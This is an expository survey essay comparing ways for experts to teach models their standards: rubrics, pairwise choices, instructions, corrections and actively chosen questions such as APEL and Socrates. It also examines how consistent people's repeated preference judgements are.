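A rubric can replace a reward model. A grading model scores replies against the rubric's criteria, which experts can read and change, and reinforcement learning favours the replies that score well. Grading can be cheap, and most of the expense is in getting good criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model for 50 steps on criteria that experts had checked, and the grader cost about $12.

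In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians helped produce grading rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, each with two model-written answers. Three physicians first chose between the answers, and they were unanimous on 55% of the questions. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that would explain the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and three-quarters of the rubrics passed on the first attempt. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per question.

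Lyu and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on either the drafts or the corrected rubrics. Its overall HealthBench score was 40.6% before training, 46.9% with the drafts and 51.0% with the corrected rubrics. Most of the gain therefore came from the drafts, which a model had written after seeing the physicians' choices, and the corrections added about four points. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts scored higher than the one trained on the corrected rubrics, 85.3% to 81.7%. HealthBench grades by rubric, so it may favour models trained on rubrics.

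The project could have compared rubrics with choices, but it didn't train a model on the physicians' choices alone. It therefore shows that training on rubrics works, but not that it works better than preference fine-tuning on those choices.

The team tested one alternative, training on answers instead of criteria. GPT-5.1 wrote 9,000 answers designed to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics on 3,000 questions. The model trained on these answers improved on those questions but showed no lasting gain on 2,000 others. This suggests that a model can learn to imitate examples without learning the standard behind them, though it doesn't settle how physicians' demonstrations would do, since a model wrote the answers.

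Another shortcut is to have a model write the criteria instead of an expert. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on rubrics that stronger models had written from reference answers, and this worked well in medicine and science. A fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what each question required. The rubrics also matched people's preferences better when their writers had a reference answer, so expert knowledge still mattered even when experts didn't write the criteria.

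### When the same experts choose and grade

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The researchers had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by asking it for more or less depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either chose between pairs of answers or graded each answer with a rubric written by other legal experts.

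Choosing did much better than scoring with rubrics. When the team pooled the judgements on each task, the ranking from choices correlated at 0.91 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubrics correlated at 0.15. A single choice favoured the better answer 67% of the time, compared with 54% for a pair of rubric scores. The median choice took less than two minutes, while grading one answer took almost five.

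However, the better answers were also longer. The team had some of the lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which the weaker answer had been rewritten to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over a coin toss. Without that share, the lawyers' choices would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics. That may be too large an adjustment, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be long. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may also have checked for content that all three levels included.

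This counts against using rubrics to rank outputs quickly. But these lawyers applied criteria that someone else wrote, while the second view is that experts should write their own. The study also measured how well people judged outputs, not what a model would learn from their judgements.

A related weakness of choices is that they mix safety with everything else a reader might like. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* chose between two answers and also scored both on several criteria. They chose an answer they had scored as more harmful in only 4% of comparisons, but in 46% the chosen answer scored no better on harmlessness than the rejected one. Often both answers may have been equally safe, in which case the choice was sensible but a model couldn't learn anything about safety from it.

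### Plain instructions

The most practical alternative to choosing among a model's outputs is to write instructions for it. A physician can add "ask about other symptoms before recommending a medicine" to the prompt, see how the next draft changes, and delete the sentence if it doesn't help. This doesn't require training a model, which matters more now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

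Even small models follow simple instructions fairly well. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Before any extra training, the open model Qwen3-4B followed every instruction in 82% of prompts, and Qwen3-8B did so in 84%. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and probably do better. But a program can't check "reassure her without dismissing the worry", so high IFEval scores don't show that a model will interpret that instruction as the physician meant it.

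In the hospital study, drafts included questions about symptoms almost as often when the prompt explained the themes as when the model was trained on pairs. Instructions may be enough when the expert can name the missing behaviour. But the Bridgewater investors wrote detailed prompts, and even the best model fell slightly short of the accuracy they wanted.

Written instructions may also stop improving before the expert runs out of things to teach. In *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had software improve a written prompt using more and more labelled examples. The prompt soon stopped getting better, while a learned string of numbers used in place of the words kept improving. The experiment covered one task, judging the sentiment of short texts, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the paper argues for offering customers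 numerical prompts. It is therefore only weak evidence about what a physician could achieve by writing to a current model.

### Corrections

Experts can also respond to what the model just wrote. A correction such as "you forgot to ask about her other medicines" takes one sentence and includes the reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to train models directly on such follow-up messages. It works because a model can often improve an answer once somebody tells it what was wrong.

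The software shows the model the original question again, this time with the user's follow-up attached, and calculates how likely each word of the first answer now is. The training signal for each word is:

log( probability with the follow-up / probability without it )

If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after the model sees the complaint, the signal is about −1.6 and training makes that word less likely. Words that become more likely get a positive signal. A correction can therefore show which part of an answer was at fault, while a choice applies to the whole answer.

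The team trained on 14,000 real conversations between ordinary users and chatbots. Qwen3-8B's win rate on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, though it got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. The team used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person, and has not yet shown that the method can learn a domain expert's standards.

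Our physician also has reason to prefer corrections because the drafts need editing anyway, so every edited reply is a demonstration that took no extra time. Shaikh and colleagues point out that DITTO can use such edits. Choosing between drafts as well would add work. But busy clinicians may fix only what is dangerous and send the rest unchanged, so their edits could leave out other changes they would like.

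### Standards that resist being written down

Supporters of choosing can reply that experts often recognise quality they can't describe. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be true of experienced lawyers, who notice persuasive force or good strategy but would struggle to list everything that produces it. In their study, however, choices beat rubrics by the smallest margin among the most senior lawyers. One might expect the opposite if this kind of recognition were the main reason choices did better. Choosing may have worked better partly because comparing two answers is easier than grading one.

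The reply has some support from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings and agreed more when choosing between two than when scoring one at a time. The difference was among the largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, as one would expect if general impressions are the hardest to turn into a score. But the experts didn't write criteria, and their closer agreement doesn't prove that they were responding to something they couldn't have explained.

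An expert may recognise a good output without being able to describe what makes it good. This is a stronger argument against instructions and rubrics than against demonstrations, because a physician can write a reassuring reply without explaining what makes it reassuring. Choosing has a clearer advantage when the expert can neither describe the desired output nor produce it, as with a treatment plan outside the physician's specialty or a design that only an artist could draw.

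Experts may not need to write criteria from scratch. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of research reports, picked the better one and gave the main reason in one to three sentences. They wrote no rubrics, and a model learned to produce rubrics from their choices. ClinAlign's physicians also chose first, then corrected criteria that a model had drafted to explain the choice. A physician can often see that a stated reason is wrong without being able to write the right one unaided. But the model may draft a sensible reason that the physician never had, and the physician may accept it because nothing in it looks wrong.

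## The case that choosing works only when someone designs the choices well

The candidates on offer limit what an expert can convey by choosing, though comparisons between choosing and writing usually take them as given. If both replies about itchy eyes ask about other symptoms, the physician's pick doesn't show whether the model should ask. On the third view, experts can do without machine-learning skill only because someone else has used that skill to prepare the choices. That person, or software they have written, has to generate candidates that include a good one, find a case on which the candidates differ, and show the difference in a form the expert can judge.

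Most of the evidence comes from computer programs. Software can run two programs and check whether their results differ, so it can search for good questions.

### Choosing a database query without reading it

Getting information out of a database requires writing a query in a language such as SQL. Language models can translate an ordinary question into SQL, but the translation may be subtly wrong. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who can't program could pick the right query from a model's attempts.

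Showing people the queries themselves would not work, since even programmers can miss the errors. For example, a model asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog might write a query that lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. The query looks right, but if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice", although neither student owns both. Anyone looking at a table of these two students can see that Alice doesn't belong in the result.

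The method, called APEL, builds such tables automatically:

1. A language model writes many queries for the same question. The team used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and drew 4,000 samples per question.
2. The software discards queries that don't run and merges those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases. It keeps the 16 most frequent groups, and each group's share of the samples becomes its starting weight.
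3. It searches for a small database on which the likeliest queries return different results.
4. A person sees the question, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
5. The software raises the weight of the queries that return the chosen result and lowers the weight of the others.
6. The person may then see another database for the same question, up to three in all. The process stops early if one query's weight passes 0.9.

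The person never sees any SQL. They need to understand the question and work out the answer from a few rows of data.

### How one choice changes the weights

The software reweights the queries using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each query's weight by the probability that the person would have made this pick if that query were the right one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose three queries have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a small database, the second returns 12 and the other two return 15. A person who is right 70% of the time picks 12.

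| Query | Weight before | Result | Chance of picking 12 if this query is right | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.3 | 12 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.2 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by 0.42 gives the new weights. The second query now has the largest weight, but the first remains quite plausible because the person may have made a mistake. If another person independently made the same pick, the second query's weight would rise to 0.70. Deleting the queries that don't fit would be faster, but a single mistake could permanently remove the right query.

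When choosing which databases to show, Zhong and colleagues assumed that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. With only two results to pick from, such a person would be right 85% of the time, because half of the random picks would be correct. The same pick would raise the second query's probability to 0.71. Designers therefore have to decide how far to trust each choice, and that decision can matter as much as the choice itself. After the study, the team estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with the other students and with Codex.

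### Which database to show

A database on which all three queries return 15 would be useless, because the person's answer couldn't change the weights. To compare more useful databases, APEL measures how uncertain the weights are, using their entropy:

H = −(sum over queries of weight × log₂ weight)

Entropy is zero when one query has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads over more queries. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the person answers, with each possible answer counted according to how probable it is:

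Expected information gain = H(now) − (sum over answers of P(answer) × H(after that answer))

In the example, the person picks 12 with probability 0.42, which leaves 1.43 bits of uncertainty, and picks 15 with probability 0.58, which leaves 1.35 bits. The average is 1.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.10 bits. A database that separated the first query from the other two would gain slightly more, 0.12 bits, because it splits the weight evenly. If the person never made mistakes, the two databases would yield 0.88 bits and 1 bit. Mistakes make a choice much less informative, so it is worth making each question easy to answer correctly.

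This is why APEL uses small databases. It generates many large random ones, keeps the one with the highest expected gain, and then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records while trying to preserve the gain. It accepts at most 30 records and breaks ties in favour of the smaller database.

Zhong and colleagues tested this procedure with a simulated person who never erred, counting the original experts' SQL as correct. With the sample databases that came with the questions, which held 33,295 records on average, the simulated person found the right query in one look for 86% of questions. The figure was 81% with one of APEL's small databases and 91% with up to three, which together held only about ten records, few enough for a person to read.

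Even a small database can confuse people if, for example, a table places the United States in Asia or the query asks for the maximum of a single number. The team therefore copied values from real databases where possible and favoured databases on which every part of the query affected the result. These adjustments made the questions easier but somewhat less informative.

### What 11 students achieved

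The participants were 11 university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL. They were lay choosers, though the questions were about everyday things like pets and concerts and needed no specialist knowledge. After a 12-minute video, they worked through 240 questions from SPIDER, a collection for which database experts had written the SQL. On average, 2.5 students looked at each question, and each saw 1.84 databases of about eight records.

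Individual picks were right 72% of the time. After all the picks, the query with the highest weight was right for 75% of the questions, the same as the experts' original SQL and higher than the 59% for Codex's most frequent query. The students helped most on hard questions, raising accuracy from 43% to 73%, compared with the experts' 63%. On easy questions the experts were more accurate, at 93% compared with 83%.

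The comparison with the experts needs care. Two of the researchers used APEL themselves to establish the correct answers, and they changed 61 of the 240 original queries. SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the changes. Some corrected obvious mistakes, such as a query for the youngest person that returned only one name when two people shared the lowest age. Still, answers reached with APEL may favour other people who use it. The experts also worked without a model's suggestions, at a time when SPIDER's creators preferred short, plausible queries that models could learn from.

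The improvement over Codex is better supported, but Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on the chosen queries, so whether doing so would produce a better model remains untested. They also didn't test whether using students costs less than hiring experts. At the rates they paid, the 240 questions cost between $300 and $500, or about $1.25 to $2.10 each. That excludes the work of building the system and the computing time, which could be several minutes for a single database. It also excludes the earlier work of experts, who wrote the SQL for the four or eight example questions in each prompt to Codex.

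Some students found the work boring. Others had to add numbers like 170,115 and 50,456, or spent a long time on questions that had no clear answer, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two Kyles. Better-designed questions could have avoided the sums. For questions like the one about Kyle, students needed a way to report that the question was unclear. They could do so in a comment box, but the system did not use the comments during the study.

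### Choosing among described behaviours

APEL's users pick a result for one small database. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Socrates, whose users pick a description of what the program should do in a whole class of situations.

Suppose Alice wants a program that blurs every face in her photos except her own, and she supplies one edited photo as an example. If she is the only blonde person and the only one smiling in that photo, several programs fit the example. One blurs everyone but Alice, another blurs everyone who isn't smiling, and a third blurs everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates could then describe an imaginary photo of Alice with two other people, one smiling but not blonde and the other blonde but not smiling, and Alice would choose whose faces should stay clear. Her possible answers, "Only Alice", "Alice and the smiling person" and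 "Alice and the blonde person", each fit exactly one of the programs.

To write a question like this, Socrates first looks for a situation that scores highly, where the score is the number of pairs of programs that behave differently, minus a deduction for each condition that makes the situation more complicated. It then groups programs that behave alike and merges the groups into at most about four of roughly equal size. For each group it finds the shortest condition that holds for every program in the group and for none outside it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turns these logical conditions into plain English.

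The reason for equal groups is easiest to see from the quantity that Barnaby and colleagues call disambiguation power:

Disambiguation power = 1 − (programs in the largest group / all remaining programs)

With 12 programs in four groups of three, any answer eliminates nine, so the power is 0.75. With groups of nine, one, one and one, the user may well pick the group of nine, which eliminates only three programs, so the power is 0.25. Power is calculated from the worst case, whereas expected information gain averages over the possible answers.

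The researchers also measured the effect of each part of the design, using simulated users who always answered correctly. Socrates normally needed 4.4 questions to find the right program. When it used any situation that separated two programs, instead of searching for the best situation, the number of questions doubled. Grouping the programs at random raised the number by 84% and made the answer options about two and a half times as complex. This is the most direct support for the third view, because only the design of the questions changed, while the programs and simulated users stayed the same.

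The study with people instead tested whether choosing a description is easier than supplying the right output. The 18 participants were computer science students with programming experience. They answered Socrates's questions in some tasks and produced the output themselves in others, by filling in a table, writing out nested data, or marking the right objects in a photo.

| Task | Correct when choosing | Correct when supplying the output | Seconds to choose | Seconds to supply |
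|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching photos | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

Choosing was clearly more accurate and took about the same time overall. It saved a statistically significant amount of time only on tables, probably because typing out a table is slow. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the format, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a whole table is almost never right. In the photo tasks, image-recognition software sometimes failed to label an object, which made it harder to mark everything correctly. The students knew how to program, so the results may not hold for a physician answering a question about nested data.

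An accuracy of 88.5% per answer gives users only about a 61% chance of getting four answers in a row right, if mistakes are independent. This is a problem for Socrates, which discards every program that doesn't fit the user's answer. Socrates found the right program in all 157 test tasks with simulated users who never erred, but real people would sometimes eliminate the right program by mistake. APEL would suit them better because it cautiously reweights programs instead of discarding them.

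For each new kind of task, Socrates also needs someone to supply software that generates programs, software that determines what those programs do, and a starting vocabulary of conditions for the questions. In the experiments, the researchers made sure the right program was always among the candidates.

### When no candidate is right

Outside an experiment, nobody can add the right answer to the candidates in advance. The candidate ceiling is the share of cases in which the candidates include an acceptable answer, and even a perfect chooser cannot exceed it. In the APEL study it was 88%, so for 12% of the questions no choice could have led to the right query. For the hardest questions the ceiling was 69%. A "none of the above" option lets people report that an acceptable answer is missing, but it doesn't supply one.

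Adding candidates helps less as the list grows. On the full set of questions, again counting the experts' SQL as correct, Codex's most frequent query was right 72% of the time. The top four queries included the right one 89% of the time, and the top 16 included it 94% of the time. Doubling the list to 32 added only one percentage point.

People who choose from a list without the answer they had in mind may settle for something else. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, tested a tool that uses GPT-4o to generate about 50 SQL queries for a question. The user narrows them down by accepting or rejecting parts of a query, starting with the parts with the highest expected information gain. The 12 participants were computer science graduate students and professionals who already knew some SQL. Seven of them had at least one task, out of five, in which they couldn't find the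 meaning they had originally given the question. When the researchers encouraged them to consider alternatives, they found ones they were satisfied with.

Five participants found a query they liked better than the one they had intended, and several didn't notice that the question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. Choosing can change what users want, so their satisfaction with the final choice is a poor test of whether the tool captured what they wanted at the start. One participant said the process felt more like validating than being in control.

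Newer models have not solved this problem. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists every sensible interpretation of 101 ambiguous questions about real databases, a task that took about two and a half hours per question. For example, a request for each nation's total revenue has at least eight possible readings, because revenue could be counted before or after discounts, with or without returned goods, and by the customer's or the supplier's country.

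The best model, GPT-5, found all the valid interpretations in 61% of tasks, and the newer GPT-6 Sol did so in 41%. At its normal and high settings, GPT-5 never produced a list both complete and free of spurious entries, so its users would have had to answer some pointless questions. Much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to ask. GPT-6 Sol wrote a correct query in 75% of tasks when the researchers supplied the right interpretation, but in only 52% when it had to find the ambiguities itself and ask a simulated user about them.

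The form of the question mattered too. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, reached 42% when the user answered a separate multiple-choice question about each ambiguous phrase, but only 29% when the user picked from a list of complete interpretations of the request. In a small study, eight people who regularly analyse data found the separate questions less demanding and less frustrating than clarifying their request in conversation.

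### Good questions with poor candidates

Many systems now select their questions by expected information gain, including the one in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025). In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (November 2026), Chan and Cotterell examined how much this method helps when the candidates come from a language model. They had in mind domain experts who know exactly what a program should do but can't write it, such as a spreadsheet user who wants a column of names in a different format.

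Their method resembles APEL. A language model proposes programs, the software weights them, and each question presents the input with the highest expected information gain. Unlike in APEL, the user supplies the right output instead of picking it from a list. The process stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the weight.

In theory, this process should need few questions. If the right program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and each answer is certain to provide at least one bit of information, the process stops after at most ten questions. If the program starts with half that weight, the process stops after at most eleven. But it can stop at a wrong program when that program starts with more weight than the right one and fits every answer given so far.

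Chan and Cotterell tested six small and medium-sized open models on 1,114 short programs, with a simulated user who never made mistakes. The models were overconfident in their first guesses. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, and in another 13% to 49%, none of the proposed programs fitted the known examples.

For five of the six models, the method was still more accurate than letting the model choose its own questions, by up to 22 percentage points. But other ways of selecting questions, including at random, were about as accurate when the rest of the method stayed the same. Selecting questions by expected information gain mainly reduced the number needed. This suggests a limit to the third view. Well-designed questions save the expert's time but can't make up for poor candidates or badly wrong starting weights. The leading models of late 2026 are much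 stronger than those in this experiment and would probably propose better programs. Chan and Cotterell leave the study of users who make mistakes to future work.

### From programs to patient messages

These methods should carry over best to expert work with short outputs that software can compare. The Bridgewater project did something similar when it sent investors only the documents on which a model and a vendor's label disagreed. Software could find those documents easily because it only had to check whether two labels, such as "irrelevant", matched.

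Replies to patients are harder, because two replies to the same message almost always differ in wording and software can't run them to find out which differences matter. Chan and colleagues say that breaking outputs into comparable parts is straightforward for SQL but challenging for free-form text. One solution they point to is to list in advance the ways outputs can differ. For patient messages, that list could be the eight themes that physicians and nurses identified in the hospital study. But an expert who can name the themes has already done much of the work of writing instructions.

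APEL also treats two queries as the same if they always return the same results, so it can't capture a preference for the more readable or the faster one, as Zhong and colleagues note. For a physician specifying how a model should reply to a worried patient, the wording is a large part of what needs to be specified.

A closer equivalent of APEL would treat instructions as the candidates and patient messages as the databases. One instruction might be to ask about other symptoms before recommending anything, and another to recommend a treatment first. Both would produce much the same reply to a patient who wants to move an appointment, but different replies to one with itchy eyes. Software could look for short messages that get different replies under different instructions, let the physician pick a reply, and reweight the instructions with Bayes' rule. None of these studies tried this.

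The main obstacle is that the physician's pick would be weaker evidence of which instruction they prefer. The two replies would probably also differ in tone and length, which could decide the pick, or they might be too alike for the pick to reveal much. Suppose that, as a result, the pick matched the physician's preferred instruction only 55% of the time instead of 70%. Each choice between two replies could then convey at most 0.01 bits, down from 0.12, and the physician would need more than ten times as many choices to specify the same thing. To avoid this, someone would have to produce replies that differ only in the respect that matters.

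## Whether people make the same choice twice

Anyone who trains a model on a physician's picks needs to know how often those picks match what the physician actually prefers. The simplest check is to show the same candidates again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with answers from recent chatbots. Its 87 participants were laypeople from an online panel, though they judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. In each pair, one answer used personal details about the participant and the other did not. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same.

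Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 judgements with their earlier choices hidden. Picking at random would give the same choice 50% of the time. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time where they had called it slightly better.

### From repeat agreement to accuracy

These figures look worse than they are, because a slip on either occasion is enough to break the match. Suppose a person has a settled favourite in each pair, picks it with probability p, and makes independent errors on the two occasions. The picks match if both are right or both are wrong:

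Repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

For strong preferences, 2 × 0.739 − 1 = 0.478, and the square root of that is 0.69, so p is about 0.85. For slight preferences, p is about 0.71. "Right" here means only that the pick matches the person's own settled preference.

Asking an expert to make the same choice several times and taking the majority raises accuracy if the picks are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each pick is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where the first term covers all three being right and the second covers exactly two.

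| First judgement | Repeat agreement | Accuracy of one pick (p) | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

A physician would therefore have to judge a pair five times before a slight preference became as reliable as a single strong one.

Earlier projects assumed that choosers were at least this reliable. Christiano and colleagues built an error rate into their reward model that implies a p of 0.95. The error rate APEL uses to choose databases implies a p of 0.85 when people have two results to pick from.

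The conversion also raises the accuracy that a reward model could reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. But if p is 0.85, a model that always predicted the participant's settled favourite would match 85% of the recorded picks, so the paper's model could still have improved considerably.

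With only 29 slight preferences, the true rate of repeat agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 75%, and with 46 strong ones, from 60% to 84%. These ranges overlap, so the study can't establish that people repeat strong preferences more reliably, though that is plausible. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch, although it isn't a reversal. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were as common on the repeat, they would account for about half of the 24 mismatches, and reversals would be much rarer than the table suggests.

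### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that p is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that a physician always picks the settled favourite on half the pairs and picks at random on the other half, having no preference. Repeat agreement would be 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, and the formula would give a p of 0.85. With that p, a majority of three picks should be right 94% of the time. But for this physician the extra picks would achieve nothing, because the picks on the first half were already right and there is no preference to find on the other half.

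People can also repeat their errors. A physician who never notices wrong doses may make exactly the same choices twice, even though they would reject some of them on reflection. Memory can also raise agreement, since someone who remembers an earlier answer may simply give it again.

By contrast, p comes out too low for someone who was sure both times but learned something in between, because the formula counts their change of mind as a slip.

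### Easy cases and close calls

Repeated choices about kidney transplants show how much consistency varies from one pair of patients to another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked lay people from an online panel which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study described each patient by five features, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the years already spent waiting. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover 52 people from this study and 19 from a smaller one that used four features.

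Boerstler and colleagues report stability, the share of a person's picks that match that person's most frequent pick, which is comparable to p, not to repeat agreement. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% on three pairs where almost everyone chose the same patient, and 86% to 88% on three controversial pairs. By the formula, a person with 87% stability would make the same pick on two showings about 77% of the time. Stability also slightly overstates consistency because it can't fall below 50%. Someone who chose by coin toss on 20 showings would score about 59% on average.

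Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. The software asked people to confirm each pick, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also spent longer on picks that differed from their usual answer. On one such pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on the unusual picks and 9.1 on the usual ones.

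The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one of the pairs with 99% stability differed in all five features. Stability depended instead on how close the choice was. The team estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's picks.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. A p of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points between two candidates' scores, and a p of 0.71 to a gap of about 0.9. Two contradictory picks are therefore evidence that the person sees little difference between the candidates, not a mistake to clean up. Designers of choice surveys in health research take a similar view. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that an inconsistent answer to a repeated question does not violate random utility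 theory, the family of models to which Bradley-Terry belongs.

This is reassuring for the proposal that experts specify behaviour by choosing, because people seem to be least consistent when they care least which option wins. But a hard choice between two options can still have large consequences. Two patients may seem equally deserving of a transplant that only one can receive, and a physician may waver between two replies because each has a serious fault.

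*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar instability among 404 lay choosers who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices, and its error rate on held-out choices was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the least stable people's held-out choices are themselves inconsistent and no model could predict them all.

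Judgements about language are no steadier. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, for instance as offensive or not. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figure for ordinary texts would probably be higher. They also searched the main archive of research on language processing and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported how often annotators repeated their own labels. Two of those papers compared different intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. Repeating a pair after ten minutes may therefore overstate how consistent a physician's choices would be a month later.

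The participants in all these studies were lay people. A physician has seen many patient messages and may have firmer preferences about them than an online panel has about kidney allocation. But a physician may also notice more considerations on each side, which would make some easy pairs harder to choose between. In Keswani and colleagues' study, participants who took more features into account were less consistent.

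### Circular choices and plainly worse options

Slips alone will sometimes produce a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, even in a person whose true order is A, B, C. This happens if the person slips only when comparing A with C, or slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one:

Probability of a circle = p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

The probability of a circle is 13% when p is 0.85, 21% when p is 0.71, and 25% for someone tossing a coin. Real choosers should produce fewer circles, because A and C usually differ more than neighbours in the order do and so are easier to tell apart. A few circles in a physician's picks therefore don't show that the physician's preferences are circular. The same circle recurring when the physician repeats the three choices would be better evidence.

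*Transitivity in health utility measurement* tested for circular preferences among students who compared states of health, such as different numbers of days a week with migraine. The researchers chose the states so that random errors were unlikely to produce more circular choices in one direction than in the other. Few students made circular choices, and neither direction was significantly more common. The experiment used a small number of health states, and many of the students had no experience of them. Replies to patients also differ in more ways than these health states do, including safety, warmth and length. A physician who judged one pair by safety and the next by warmth could make circular choices without making any random errors.

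Another test offers people an option that is plainly worse than the alternative. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, students chose between job descriptions, and 5% of medical students, 8% of nursing students, 3% of pharmacy students and 6% of laboratory students picked the worse job. These were trainees choosing a job for themselves, not professionals judging work in their field. The researchers kept the answers of students who picked the worse job because a choice that looks irrational may have a sensible reason, such as distrust of an offer that seems too good.

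*Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* describes a survey that repeated its fifth question near the end and closed with a question in which one option was clearly better. Software that collects a physician's choices could easily include both checks. For the second, it could show two replies, one of which contains an obvious and dangerous error. Choosing that reply would suggest that the physician had stopped reading carefully, but rejecting it wouldn't show that they could spot a subtle error.

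### Scores that contradict choices

Instead of choosing, an expert could give each reply a score, and the reply with the higher score would count as the pick. If people had fully settled preferences, the two methods should favour the same replies. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. One group of 13 crowd workers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The methods gave different results for about 59% of the pairs, but most of the mismatches involved ties:

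| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Tied on scores, but one answer won the comparison | 27.5% |
| One answer scored higher, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Many of the ties probably come from the scale. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so two decent answers could easily get the same score even if a reader comparing them directly would prefer one. When both methods had a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

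Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so even the flat reversals don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Two groups that had both compared the answers would also have disagreed on many pairs. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, counting a pair as half an agreement if just one side called it a tie. In PRISM-X, where the same people gave both ratings and rankings, their top ratings and top rankings matched 68.8% of the time.

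The crowd workers' explanations suggest that people also notice different things under the two methods. For one pair of answers, workers who compared them preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who scored them one at a time penalised the denser one for not following the instructions. A physician might likewise notice tone when comparing two replies, but consider whether a reply is good enough to send when reading it alone.

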